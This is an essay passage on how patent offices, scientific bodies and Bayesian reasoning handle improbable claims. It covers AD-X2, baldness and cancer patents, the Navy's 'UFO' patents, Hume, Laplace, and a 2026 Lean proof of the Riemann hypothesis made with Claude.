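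### AD-X2 and the director's dismissal

The second product, AD-X2, nearly ended the career of a later Bureau director. It was a packet of salts that motorists added to car batteries. Hard crystals of lead sulfate can build up on the plates of a lead–acid battery until it no longer charges properly. Manufacturers had been selling salts as a cure since the 1920s, and the Bureau had been testing and condemning them since 1925.

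Jess Ritchie, a Californian businessman, began selling the battery additive AD-X2 in the late 1940s (Martin, 2025). It contained magnesium sulfate and sodium sulfate, both common ingredients in earlier additives. Ritchie insisted that his was different, and Merle Randall, a retired Berkeley chemist who had co-written a standard textbook on thermodynamics, supported him. The National Bureau of Standards tested AD-X2 repeatedly, once working with Ritchie, and found no effect. In February 1953 the Post Office used these results to issue a fraud order, which stopped Ritchie's company from doing business by mail.

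The Bureau belonged to the Department of Commerce, and the new secretary of commerce, Sinclair Weeks, had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. Weeks persuaded the postmaster general to suspend the fraud order. In late March, one of his assistant secretaries asked the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign. Weeks said the Bureau had not been objective enough, because it had ignored "the play of the market place".

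Scientists protested at once. According to NIST, nearly 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave, and their departure would have ended several programmes of military importance. The governing council of the American Physical Society declared that a scientist has a duty to investigate "without shading his conclusions under political or other pressures" (APS News, *This Month in Physics History*, 2024). On 17 April Weeks agreed that Astin could stay while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the Bureau's work.

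Testing for regulators was a tiny part of that work, costing about $25,000 in 1952, or 0.05 percent of the Bureau's budget. If a minister controls all of a laboratory's funding and its director's job, the laboratory can lose far more from an unwelcome result than it earns from the test.

### Laboratory tests and satisfied customers

A Senate committee questioned Astin for two days in June 1953. Several senators could not believe that thousands of businessmen would keep buying a useless product. They asked why the Bureau had not tested AD-X2 in vehicles on the road.

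Astin replied that a laboratory test was more practical than a field test, because the laboratory could keep everything the same except the additive. A common rule of thumb for sample size supports him. Each of the two groups needs about 16 × (s/d)² batteries, where d is the difference to be detected and s is the typical variation between batteries. Suppose an additive lengthens battery life by 5 percent. If batteries in the laboratory also vary by about 5 percent, 16 in each group should usually be enough. If weather and driving habits make batteries on the road vary by 30 percent, each group needs nearly 600.

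A laboratory can control conditions so tightly that it leaves out the ones that matter. The Bureau had also run fairly short tests and used statistics to draw conclusions about a battery's whole life. The senators had little experience of such methods, and each step in the argument was another thing they could doubt. The Bureau could not settle the matter from theory either, because battery engineering in 1953 still relied mainly on trial and experience.

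The Bureau's scientists had a good explanation for the happy customers. The instructions for AD-X2 told people to clean the battery's terminals, top up and stir the liquid, and recharge it slowly. Those steps can revive a weak battery without any additive. Astin did not press this point, because he would testify only to what he knew for certain, and he said that explaining customers' behaviour would require market research. A field trial could have tested the explanation by giving half the drivers AD-X2 and half a dummy powder, with the same instructions and no way of telling which they had. The trial would have been slow and costly, but it would have answered the senators' most sensible question.

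The National Academy's committee of eleven scientists reported that autumn. Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) quotes its findings that the Bureau's tests were "excellent" and that AD-X2 was "without merit". Because Weeks had requested the review himself, it was difficult for him to reject the findings. He kept Astin, who ran the Bureau until 1969.

The senators' committee still considered AD-X2 unresolved, and the Post Office cited that view when it cancelled the fraud order at about the same time. It also announced that it could not prove Ritchie had intended to deceive anyone. Tests of the additive could not show what he believed. Ritchie promised to put AD-X2 into every battery in the United States. Martin concludes that the scientists had won a political victory without persuading the government that they were right about the salts.

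## True claims rejected and false claims accepted

The National Bureau of Standards was right about both Newman's machine and AD-X2, but other institutions have rejected true claims (false negatives) and accepted false ones (false positives). A stricter standard of proof usually produces fewer false positives and more false negatives, so an institution's record has to include both kinds of error.

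### Baldness and the credibility lag

Seymore uses the term "credibility lag" for the delay between something becoming possible and scientists or patent examiners believing it. Part of the delay occurs because journal reviewers tend to reject results that conflict with accepted theory. The geneticist Barbara McClintock published evidence in 1951 that genetic structure could change. Other scientists took about thirty years to accept it, and she won a Nobel Prize in 1983.

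Patent examiners add to the delay because they rely on scientists to learn what is credible, do no research of their own and have little time to keep up with a field. An inventor can permanently lose the chance to get a patent because of this delay. Under the American rules Seymore describes, inventors must apply within a year of publishing an invention. If an examiner refuses an application as incredible and scientists accept the idea five years later, it is usually too late to apply again, because the first application may itself count as a publication.

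Seymore's first example is baldness treatments. The applicant in *In re Oberweger* (1940) sought to patent a paste of bone marrow, clover oil and alcohol for regrowing hair, and supplied testimonials and a doctor's sworn statement. The appeal court compared the paste to "many hundreds of similar concoctions" and upheld the refusal without discussing whether the ingredients could work.

*In re Ferens* (1969) concerned a baldness treatment that combined an electric current with an ointment made from jaborandi, a Brazilian shrub. Medical writers had reported since the 1890s that pilocarpine, a drug in the shrub's leaves, could make hair grow. The court upheld this refusal too, largely because earlier baldness treatments had failed.

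Ten years later the Patent Office granted the drug company Upjohn a patent for growing hair with minoxidil. Upjohn had developed minoxidil as a pill for high blood pressure, and patients who took it grew hair on their cheeks, foreheads and hands. The Office later granted hundreds of baldness patents, some for treatments containing jaborandi. The Federal Circuit did not declare baldness treatment believable until *Cortright* in 1999, twenty years after the minoxidil patent.

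These cases are weaker evidence of a lag than they look. Upjohn applied in August 1977 and had its patent by February 1979, so the Office was quick to accept a baldness treatment that worked. Seymore gives no evidence that Oberweger's paste or Ferens's treatment worked. Ferens relied on statements from a neuropsychiatrist and 21 laypeople, but the court thought these did not show that the treatment had caused the hair growth. The courts may have reached the right decisions, but they were wrong to reason from the failure of other people's remedies.

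### Cancer drugs

The cancer cases make Seymore's point better. In 1959 the Patent Office's appeal board allowed a patent claim for a drug that produced remission in myeloid leukaemia. The applicant needed two earlier appeals, a large body of clinical evidence, approval from the Food and Drug Administration and an endorsement from the American Medical Association. The Office then had proof in its own files that a drug could work against one kind of cancer.

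The board nevertheless ruled a year later, in *Ex parte Moore*, that any suggestion that a different applicant's compounds could treat cancer was incredible. *In re Citron* (1963) concerned a serum extracted from cancerous tissue, and the application reported tests in rats and humans. The board demanded "clear and convincing proof", a higher standard than applicants normally have to meet, and the court upheld the refusal. Judge Giles Rich worried that dishonest people would use a patent to make an unproven treatment look as if the government had approved it, as 19th-century sellers of "patent medicines" had done.

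The court accepted in *In re Jolles* (1980) that a claim to treat a specific cancer was not inherently unbelievable, 21 years after the board had allowed the leukaemia drug. Applicants still had to supply results from human patients until 1995, when the Federal Circuit ruled in *Brana* that animal tests were enough. It reasoned that requiring human trials, which are expensive, would keep many companies from patenting promising drugs, and so from developing them. Seymore thinks the old standard probably shut out a troubling number of good inventions, but nobody has counted them.

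### Flying machines without balloons

The Patent Office once grouped aeroplanes with perpetual motion machines. Cocks reports in *Interstellar IP* that after 1880 it required working models only for perpetual motion machines and "flying machines which have no balloon attachment". He quotes a 1900 brochure in which patent agent Victor J. Evans told inventors that the Office refused to patent such flying machines. Evans also described the rule requiring models of perpetual motion machines nearly eighty years before Newman applied, so Seymore's suggestion that the modern rule began with Newman is unlikely to be right.

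The Office had treated flying machines like overbalanced wheels, which would have to create energy to work. Birds had already shown that flight was possible, and gliders had carried people in the 1890s. Inventors still needed a light enough engine and a way to steer. The Wright brothers flew in December 1903. The Office dropped its rule in the early 1900s and granted them a patent for a "Flying Machine" in 1906.

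In *Patent Reality Checks*, his written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Contreras (2021) describes how too little scepticism could also have harmed the Wrights. He imagines the Patent Office letting an earlier pioneer, such as Otto Lilienthal, patent the idea of a piloted fixed-wing aircraft before anyone had built one that worked under power. The patent's owner could then have sued the Wrights for infringement when they built theirs. This is a good argument for asking inventors for a working model, which the Wrights could have supplied from December 1903, but not for refusing to patent any flying machine without a balloon.

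### Patents on machines that cannot work

The Patent Office has also granted patents on devices that contradict physics. IPBiz's *Rislove* (2007) quotes a 2006 study by Daniel Rislove, who blamed this partly on the procedural hurdles that courts had set for the Office. He concluded that these hurdles and problems in the examination process make rejections for inoperability "the exception rather than the rule".

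One such patent, number 6,362,718, covers a "motionless electromagnetic generator". Harness IP's *Can you Patent Something that Doesn’t Work?* quotes the patent's description of a magnetic device that, once operating, produces electrical power "without an external application of input power". A permanent magnet holds only a limited amount of energy, so a generator that ran on one indefinitely would be a perpetual motion machine of the first kind. In 1959, the Office granted a man named Dean a patent on his "Sky Hook", which Colorado Lawyer classes as perpetual motion.

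Harness IP suggests that applicants are more likely to get a patent on an impossible machine if they avoid a title that makes the impossibility obvious. A search for suspicious words would have flagged Ahmad's harmless heat-recovery system and missed the motionless generator.

Harness IP found 239 published applications and 27 granted patents in the American patent class for perpetual motion. These figures do not give an error rate, because the patent office has published most applications only since 2000, and only reading each of the 27 patents would show whether it claims anything impossible.

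Contreras argues that a patent on something that does not work can do harm. It can stop a later inventor from patenting a version that does work. Its owner can also sue that inventor, and courts presume that the patent is valid until someone proves otherwise. Some officials think such patents are harmless. When *Nature* reported in 2005 on a patent for an antigravity spacecraft, an adviser at the Patent Office said it caused no problems "because the patents are useless".

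This happened with two patents from Theranos, which raised hundreds of millions of dollars for blood-testing devices that, according to the journalist John Carreyrou, it never produced. In March 2020 the patents' new owner, Labrador Diagnostics, sued a manufacturer that was about to release a COVID-19 test. Labrador's parent company quickly ended the suit because of public anger.

Theranos and the South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk both claimed things that were difficult but that no law of physics forbids. Theranos claimed to test a drop of blood for many diseases, and Hwang claimed to have made stem cells from a cloned human embryo. Hwang had falsified key data. The American patent examiner knew this, as he cited a news article about the scandal, but he suggested that a sworn statement about the data might be enough to overcome his objection. Hwang supplied one and received his patent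 in 2014.

### The Navy vouches for an inventor

Influential supporters can make a weak claim harder to refuse. Several members of Congress took up Newman's case and held hearings on whether to force the Patent Office to grant him a patent. According to IPBiz, the effort failed after Newman did badly under questioning from Senator John Glenn.

Salvatore Pais, an aerospace engineer at the US Navy's Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division (NAWCAD), had more effective support. The Navy applied for patents on his inventions, including a craft that would travel through air, water and space inside an electromagnetic field that cancelled its inertia. The Daily Beast's *Did the Navy Try to Design Its Own UFO?* reports that the examiner, Philip Bonzell, first rejected the application because the craft would need an absurd amount of power. According to The War Zone's *Docs Show Navy Got ‘UFO’ Patent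 Granted By Warning Of Similar Chinese*, the Office granted the patent after James Sheehy, the chief technology officer for naval aviation, told it that China was making similar advances. A Chinese research programme would have given the Navy a reason to want the craft, but no evidence that it could fly.

The War Zone's *Navy's Advanced Aerospace Tech Boss Claims Key 'UFO' Patent Is Operable* describes a generator meant to create a field strong enough to shield ships and satellites from missiles. After an initial rejection, Pais and the Navy's attorney told the patent examiner in July 2018 that the generator was operable, though they also called it a "formative invention". The Navy got its patent.

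The other was a room-temperature superconductor, a material that would carry electricity without resistance and without the extreme cooling that most superconductors need. When the examiner rejected the application, Sheehy signed a declaration that the superconductor was "operable and enabled via the physics described in the patent application", and assured the examiner that he knew the relevant physics well. The Navy's attorney, Mark Glut, argued that the declaration overcame the rejection, that the Office had to give factual reasons for its doubts, and that the examiner had relied on "perceived mainstream science". The examiner still wanted evidence that the superconductor worked, and the appeal was undecided when The War Zone reported on it in 2019.

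The Navy was already testing the idea behind the generator. NAWCAD's *The High Energy Electromagnetic Field Generator (HEEMFG)*, an internal project sheet, describes a one-year study meant to show by experiment that very strong fields were feasible, but the study lasted three years. NAWCAD's *HEEMFG Coin Cell Capacitor Spin Test* sets out a plan to spin an electrically charged disk at high speed. In The War Zone's *The Navy Finally Speaks Up About Its Bizarre “UFO Patent” Experiments*, a NAWCAD spokesman says the work cost $508,000, mostly in salaries, and ended in September 2019 without proving the "Pais Effect".

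The Navy had been testing the idea for 21 months when Pais and the attorney told the examiner that the generator was operable, and the tests never proved the idea. The examiner could have asked the Navy for its results.

Examiners were firmer with other applicants. Cocks describes five applications from 2002 to 2018, for a time-displacement device, a wormhole generator, a teleporter, a gravitational-wave engine and a warp drive. Examiners rejected all five, in two cases inviting the applicant to send a working model, and every applicant gave up. Five hand-picked cases cannot prove that the Navy's name made the difference, but Sheehy's declaration gave the examiner a reason to trust the applicant, though no measurements.

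Glut also made effective use of the presumption that applicants are telling the truth, which the court had applied to cancer drugs in *Brana*. This presumption protects an honest inventor with an unlikely drug, but it also makes it harder for a patent office to refuse a patent on an unlikely force field.

### What separated the true claims

| Claim | Did it contradict a well-tested law? | What other people could check |
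|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | No | Gliders in the 1890s, then the Wrights' flights |
| Minoxidil | No | Unexpected hair growth in patients with high blood pressure |
| Leukaemia drug (1959) | No | Clinical results and published studies |
| Motionless generator | Yes | No confirmed surplus of power |
| Pais's field generator | Physicists told The War Zone that it had no scientific basis | Three years of Navy tests without proof |
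| Hwang's stem cells | No | Published data that proved false |

None of the true claims broke a well-tested law, and neither did the claim that stones fall from the sky, which the Paris Academy wrongly doubted. But the false claims by Hwang and Theranos didn't break one either, so checking for a broken law would not have caught them. The true claims also had partial results that people with no stake in them could see. For example, patients on Upjohn's drug grew hair whether or not their doctors believed in baldness treatments.

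Partial results are easier to recognize in hindsight. Ferens could point to decades of reports on pilocarpine, but neither the Office nor the court examined them. Scientists may also have reason to avoid surprising claims. Seymore cites a 2009 study of polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out to be a mistake. Researchers who had written for or against it later lost citations and income. If even critics suffer such losses, scientists may leave a true claim unchecked for a long time.

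### Seymore's alternative to judging credibility

Seymore proposes that examiners rely on enablement alone, using the factors American courts already apply from *In re Wands* (1988). These include how much guidance the applicant gives, how predictable the field is and how broad the claim is. For seemingly impossible inventions, Seymore would give most weight to working examples, which are reports of experiments the applicant has carried out.

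He illustrates the method with an imaginary application for turning the metal antimony into gold by heating it. The applicant reports how much antimony went in and how much gold came out, but not where the antimony came from. The examiner asks and learns that the Idaho supplier's antimony is 10 per cent gold. If the applicant had started with 100 grams of this antimony and ended with 8 grams of gold, he would have recovered less than the 10 grams already there, so the examiner could reject the claim without using the word "alchemy".

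Seymore based this on a real application from 1897. Edward Brice had built a factory in Chicago to make gold and, after two rejections, asked to demonstrate his process. The Patent Office had no laboratory, so the Treasury let him use the US Mint. The Mint's director bought the materials from reputable dealers, so Brice could not have added gold to them, and had three experts carry out the process. They recovered less gold than the materials had contained.

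Citron's case supports independent testing more than it supports Seymore's proposal. Citron's application already contained a working example, with tests in rats and humans, and the examiner did not believe it. Under Seymore's system, somebody would still have to decide whether to believe the applicant's results. In his imaginary case, the examiner has only the applicant's word for where the antimony came from and how much gold it produced, and an examiner short of time would probably look harder at the antimony's purity because the claim sounded like alchemy.

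Contreras similarly objects that asking for more information has limited value when an inventor is dishonest. He would have applicants whose claims seem doubtful demonstrate the invention to an outside auditor, or convince the auditor that it could be made to work. Such an audit is closer to what happened at the Mint. Inventors who passed would have a stronger patent, because courts would presume that their description was adequate. But an examiner would have to decide which applications were doubtful enough to audit, which would bring back the judgement about credibility that Seymore wants to remove.

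Working examples also take time and money. Inventors often need a patent to attract the investors who will pay for the experiments, and in many countries they lose their rights if they disclose anything before applying. Seymore replies that patents on untested ideas teach the public little and can block the people who later make those ideas work. Such patents are common. The law allows patents to describe experiments that the inventors have never performed, known as "prophetic examples". Contreras cites research by Janet Freilich, who found that these make up 17 per cent of the experiments described in recent American chemistry and biology patents.

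Others would keep the usefulness requirement and apply it more often. Risch (2018), in *The Quest to Patent Perpetual Motion*, calls it "underused and misunderstood". The requirement gives examiners an easy ground for rejecting perpetual motion machines, but Seymore's method would be more useful for cancer drugs and baldness treatments, where examiners have often judged an invention by the reputation of its field.

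### The outsiders nobody remembers

People who defend a rejected claim often point to outsiders who turned out to be right. Journals rejected early work by Enrico Fermi on radioactive decay and by Hans Krebs on how cells produce energy, and both men later won Nobel Prizes. Seymore cites one published list of 18 ideas that scientists were slow to recognize and another of 47.

A list of vindicated claims cannot show how often rejected claims are true. If scientists had rejected 500 claims, 47 vindications would mean that nearly one in ten was right. If they had rejected 50,000, it would be fewer than one in a thousand. Historians remember McClintock, but few keep track of people whose ideas failed. Jacob's study of the Paris Academy is unusual because she tried to identify everyone who had sent in a paper on squaring the circle. She found about 150 people, none of whom had succeeded.

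The records are also incomplete because some inventors with sound ideas never apply, expecting a refusal, and others give up after one. Seymore cites an estimate that 95 per cent of patents are never used, and few people test an invention they do not intend to use, so mistaken grants can go unnoticed. To estimate how often it makes each kind of error, the Patent Office could ask specialists to review a random sample of the inventions it refused as unworkable twenty years ago, and pay laboratories to build a random sample of those it approved.

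## How much evidence an improbable claim needs

Patent examiners ask for more evidence from an inventor who contradicts physics than from one who improves a door hinge. Philosophers and mathematicians worked out why this is reasonable in the 18th and early 19th centuries, partly by thinking about miracles. Their reasoning can be written as a short formula, which also shows how reliable a test has to be and when a claim isn't worth testing.

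### Hume on miracles

The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that people believe witnesses because experience has taught them that witnesses usually tell the truth. Experience has also taught them that lead does not hang in the air and that the dead stay dead. When a witness reports that a dead man has come back to life, these experiences conflict, and a sensible person sides with the stronger. Hume concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false.

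Hume distinguished events that contradict experience from events that merely lie outside it. His example was an Indian prince who refused to believe in frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned well in wanting very strong testimony, even though he was wrong about frost. But frost did not contradict the prince's experience, because he had never seen water in a cold climate. An examiner faced with a claim to have regrown a tooth is in much the same position.

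Hume also accepted that testimony could sometimes be enough to support an improbable claim. If writers in every language agreed that the whole earth had gone dark for eight days in January 1600, and travellers everywhere brought home the same story, he thought philosophers should believe it and look for the cause. But if every historian of England agreed that Queen Elizabeth had died, spent a month in her grave and then ruled for three more years, he would assume that her death had been faked. The darkness seemed possible to him because many analogies suggested that nature could decay, whereas fraud and folly were common enough to explain the queen's return.

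For miracles that supported a new religion, Hume recommended "a general resolution, never to lend any attention" to the testimony. The Paris Academy adopted a similar default refusal 27 years later. But Hume also noticed a drawback to such a policy. Educated people ignore a new religion while it is small, and by the time they want to expose it, the records and witnesses are gone. Similarly, when Orffyreus's maid said in 1727 that she had cranked his wheel at Kassel, it had already been in pieces for six years.

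### Laplace's urns

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a numerical example of this kind of weighing. He imagined a witness who lies one time in ten. Someone draws a ball from an urn that holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the witness reports that it was white.

In 10,000 such draws, the white ball should come up 10 times, and the witness will truthfully report it 9 times. A black ball should come up 9,990 times, and the witness will falsely call it white 999 times. Only 9 of the 1,008 reports of a white ball are therefore true, less than 1 per cent, even though the witness is honest nine times out of ten. If the urn holds a million balls, only 9 in 1,000,008 reports of a white ball are true.

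An improbable event does not always cause this problem. Suppose the balls are numbered from 1 to 1,000 and the witness reports number 79. That draw was just as unlikely as the white ball, but the report is still 90 per cent likely to be true. A liar has 999 wrong numbers to choose from and would rarely pick 79, whereas a liar who has seen a black ball can only say "white". But if the witness has bet on 79, and one lie in nine would therefore name that number, the report is only 7.5 per cent likely to be true. Keely's reports about his motor deserved similar doubt, since he was using them to raise money.

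Laplace concluded that the more extraordinary an event is, the stronger the proof it needs. But he also called it unphilosophical to deny something only because nobody could yet explain it, and said people should examine such things more carefully.

### The maxim about extraordinary claims

Other writers had already expressed the idea in words. O'Toole (2021), in *Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence*, traces it to Benjamin Bayly, who wrote in 1708 that very extraordinary matters require "a very extraordinary proof". Skepticblog's *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (2012) quotes a 1975 letter by the sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who compared a witness who reports seeing two men shake hands with one who reports seeing two men float in the air. Truzzi wrote that the first might be lying and the second telling the truth, but scientists would still require more evidence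 from the second.

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the maxim "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" in 1979. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, points out that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", and that scientists have used the maxim to dismiss ideas that were only new. One was the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid caused a sudden cooling about 12,900 years ago, which some physical evidence supported, including iridium and glass spherules in sediment of the right age. Deming would reserve "extraordinary" for claims that a massive amount of existing evidence contradicts. His definition covers perpetual motion but not most claims that people merely find surprising. He also notes that Sagan thought "the extraordinary should certainly be pursued".

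Some claims only sound extraordinary. IAI's *Carl Sagan was wrong* gives the example that everybody regularly inhales molecules from Julius Caesar's last breath. The atmosphere is about ten thousand billion billion times the volume of a breath, and a breath contains roughly that many molecules, so each breath we take should include about one molecule from Caesar's last. Anybody who does this calculation will find the claim likely without new evidence.

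### Bayes' rule and its ceiling

Bayes' rule, named after the English clergyman Thomas Bayes, replaces the word "extraordinary" with a number. In its simplest form, it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the chance that the claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, before anyone sees the new evidence. The posterior odds are the same ratio after the evidence is taken into account. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In Laplace's example, the prior odds of a white ball are 1 to 999. The witness says "white" 90 per cent of the time when the ball is white and 10 per cent of the time when it is black, so the likelihood ratio is 9. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 9 to 999, which again means 9 true reports in 1,008.

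Suppose an inventor's machine passes a test. Let f be the probability that a false claim would pass, whether through fraud, a faulty meter or an honest mistake. The likelihood ratio is the probability that a true claim would pass, divided by f. Because no probability exceeds 1, the ratio can't exceed 1/f. A more spectacular demonstration raises this limit only if a false claim is less likely to pass it.

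If a claim has a prior probability of one in a million and only 1 per cent of false claims would pass a test, the likelihood ratio of a pass is at most 100. A claim that passes therefore has at most about a one in 10,000 chance of being true. For a pass to raise that chance to 50 per cent, no more than about one in a million false claims could pass the test.

A more ordinary claim needs much less evidence. Suppose a claim starts with a 30 per cent chance of being true, and true claims pass the test 90 per cent of the time while false ones pass 10 per cent of the time. The prior odds are 3 to 7 and the likelihood ratio is 9, so a pass raises the odds to 27 to 7, a probability of about 79 per cent. A failure lowers the probability to between 4 and 5 per cent. A fairly crude test can therefore be very useful for an ordinary claim, although it would be almost worthless for perpetual motion.

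| Chance before the test | After a pass, ratio 9 | After a pass, ratio 100 | After a pass, ratio 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 79 per cent | 98 per cent | over 99.9 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 8 per cent | 50 per cent | over 99.9 per cent |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 111,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 per cent |

The likelihood ratios of independent tests multiply, so three tests with a ratio of 100 would together give a million. Laplace calculated that if two witnesses, one truthful nine times in ten and the other seven times in ten, both report the same number drawn from an urn of a hundred, they are right 2,079 times in 2,080. But he assumed that they had no secret agreement. Repeats of a test are not independent if the same trick could defeat them all. Karl's officials sealed the Kassel wheel in its room twice, and a cord through the post would have defeated both tests. If one false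 claim in 200 depends on a trick that a test cannot detect, repeating the test can never raise the likelihood ratio above 200, so a different kind of test would help more.

Psychologists ran into the same problem with Daryl Bem, who reported evidence from nine studies that people could sense future events. Psychologists usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 per cent of the time. A result that just meets this standard is at most about 20 times as likely if the effect is real as if it is not. Nine independent studies with a ratio of 20 would multiply to about 500 billion, enough to overcome almost any doubt. *Replications in Comparative Cognition* reports that critics found statistical warning signs in Bem's work, but that the effect's implausibility was the clearest reason to expect it not to replicate. The low prior gave researchers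 good reason to suspect that false results were passing much more than 5 per cent of the time.

### When refusing to look is rational

An institution does not have to examine every claim that might be true. Examining a claim is worthwhile only if p × V is greater than C, where p is the probability that the claim is true, V is the value of finding out that it is, and C is the cost of the examination. Laplace similarly advised people in everyday life to make sure that the benefit they hope for, multiplied by its probability, at least equals the possible loss multiplied by its probability.

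Testing Newman's machine cost at least $100,000. At that price, testing a claim with a 30 per cent chance of being true makes sense if the discovery would be worth more than about $333,000. If the claim had one chance in a million, the discovery would have to be worth more than $100 billion.

Inventors of perpetual motion machines can reply that free energy would be worth far more than $100 billion. Laplace answered a similar argument about religion. Witnesses promise an infinity of happy lives to anyone who follows certain rules, so even a tiny chance that the promise is true seems enough reason to follow them. Laplace objected that lying witnesses have every reason to promise as much as possible, so a bigger promise makes them less believable. Likewise, a promoter can double a machine's supposed value without doing any work on it.

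The formula also favors the inventor because it assumes the test would settle the matter. A pass that leaves one chance in 10,000 that the machine works would not persuade anyone to build a power station, and would be useful only if it led to a stricter test. One in a million is probably far too high a starting probability for an overbalanced wheel.

C includes more than the laboratory's bill. Deming quotes two geologists who feared that taking "spectacular stories" seriously would use up scientists' limited credibility. An examination can also give a promoter something to advertise, as the Bureau of Standards discovered with Aquella. But a test that lowers C can make a claim worth examining when it was not before. With Nicole's tables, for example, the Academy could have gone on checking values of π with very little effort after 1775, although an exact construction had so little value that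 even that effort was hard to justify.

### What 300 failures can prove

The Academy also argued from experience. Laplace's rule of succession turns a record like the Academy's into a probability. If something has happened n times without exception, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will happen again. After 300 failed papers on squaring the circle, the chance that the next would fail is 301/302, which leaves a chance of 1/302, or about 0.3 per cent, that it would succeed.

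The rule assumes that the unknown success rate, r, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For a given r, the probability of 300 failures in a row is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which averages 1/301 over all possible values of r. The probability of 300 failures followed by a success is r(1 − r)³⁰⁰, which averages 1/(301 × 302). Dividing the second average by the first gives 1/302, the probability that the next attempt succeeds after 300 failures. Similar arithmetic limits what a run of failure-free tests can show about the safety of an AI system.

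The rule wrongly treats the papers as independent attempts with the same chance of success. Some authors, such as Ancelot, sent the same mistake several times, and counting each of the 150 authors once would raise the figure to 1/152. Most of the authors had also misunderstood the problem, so their failures are weak evidence of how a well-trained mathematician would have done.

A deeper problem is that the rule gives no initial weight to a success rate of exactly zero, which is the true rate if the circle cannot be squared. No number of failures can therefore justify concluding under this rule that the task is impossible. Suppose instead that somebody in 1775 had given the problem a 50 per cent chance of being impossible and spread the other 50 per cent evenly over every success rate. After 300 failed papers, this different starting assumption alone would lower the chance of success on the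 next paper from 1 in 302 to about 1 in 91,000.

Laplace took recorded history as 5,000 years. From the number of past sunrises alone, he calculated odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day, but he added that the odds were far higher for anyone who knew why it rises. Similarly, physics gives much stronger grounds for doubting a perpetual motion machine than any number of failed attempts could.

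### Disagreements about the starting point

People can reach opposite conclusions from the same test if they start with different priors, and Bayes' rule does not supply the prior. If a claim passes a test and the pass has a likelihood ratio of 9, someone who gave the claim a 30 per cent chance beforehand should now believe it, while someone who gave it a 1 per cent chance should still doubt it. In the BlackLight case, Marchant did not know enough physics to choose a prior with any confidence.

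This is a serious objection to treating the formula's result as an official answer. It matters less when the test is good, because a ratio of a million would bring both people to more than 99.9 per cent. Priors are also more than a matter of taste. *Replications in Comparative Cognition* reports that groups of experts have been surprisingly good at identifying, through bets or forecasts, studies that will not replicate. An institution could ask several experts for a prior before the test, calculate the result for the highest and lowest, and look for a stricter test if the two results differ.

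### Confidence in a theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Perpetual Motion Beliefs* (2008) describes a man who believed his system of wheels and gears could push itself along without pushing against anything else, and who said he had a spreadsheet that proved it. Classical mechanics requires momentum to be conserved, so a spreadsheet based on it can show such a push only if it contains a mistake. Yudkowsky thinks the extra gears had only made the machine complicated enough for its inventor to miss the error, and that people likewise complicate their arguments until they miss the errors in them.

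He also rejects the reply that a low probability leaves people free to believe what they like. Nobody can prove that a broken egg will not put itself back together, but anyone who drops an egg should still expect it to stay broken.

The proof about the spreadsheet assumes that classical mechanics is true. Deming points out that physicists trusted Newton's mechanics for more than two centuries before they found that it fails at speeds close to that of light. A machine that looks impossible might therefore work because the theory is wrong. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that a law fails under the conditions inside a machine, and one chance in 1,000 that the inventor has found a way to use such a failure if it occurs. The machine then has one chance in 10 million of working, even if the theory gives it none.

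This argument does little to help the inventor of a perpetual-motion wheel. Relativity replaced Newton's formulas but kept the conservation of energy and momentum, and weights on slowly turning wheels are among the things physicists understand best. The argument helps much more when the "law" is only a common opinion. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay asked how to tell a conservation law from the old, mistaken belief that adult brains hardly change. Another suggested looking at how much evidence supports the principle, how simple it is and how closely it connects with other successful theories. The first reader agreed, but said that people easily mistake consensus for knowledge and that no index shows how much evidence supports a common belief.

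### Rules that are almost always right

A sceptical rule can be accurate and still fail to catch the rare exceptions that matter. *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (Alexander, 2022) describes experts who are meant to spot such exceptions but always give the usual answer. A rock with the rule written on it could replace them. One of Alexander's examples, quoted in thezvi's *Rock is Strong*, is a security guard in a building that thieves target once every decade or two. Each noise he checks turns out to be the wind, so he eventually stops checking. If he hears one noise a night and a robber comes once in 15 years, he will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time but miss the only robbery.

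Alexander adds that experts who all rely on the same rule can seem to confirm one another. If the rule is to reject every claim, they are as likely to reject a true claim as a false one. Their rejections then have a likelihood ratio of 1, so by Bayes' rule they should not change anybody's mind, however many experts agree. D'Alembert's one-line dismissal of a paper on the circle gave readers little beyond his general opinion of such papers. Nicole's tables gave them more information, because a correct value of π would have passed.

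Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, show how to deal with an improbable claim that turns out to be true. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that such proofs appear every year and that almost all are wrong. A mathematician who ignored them all would have had an excellent record until 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a correct proof he had produced with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

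Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions that people should ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), describes how the checkers answered them. Each question deals with a different way for a false proof to pass, so together they lower f:

- **The code might prove the wrong statement.** Alpöge had used the definition already in Lean's mathematical library, which experts had repeatedly checked.
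- **The code might not run.** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained identical proof files.
- **Someone might have changed a definition or slipped in an extra assumption.** The checkers wrote out the hypothesis in a separate file, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.
- **Lean itself might have a bug, as it once did.** Several independently written programs checked the whole proof again.

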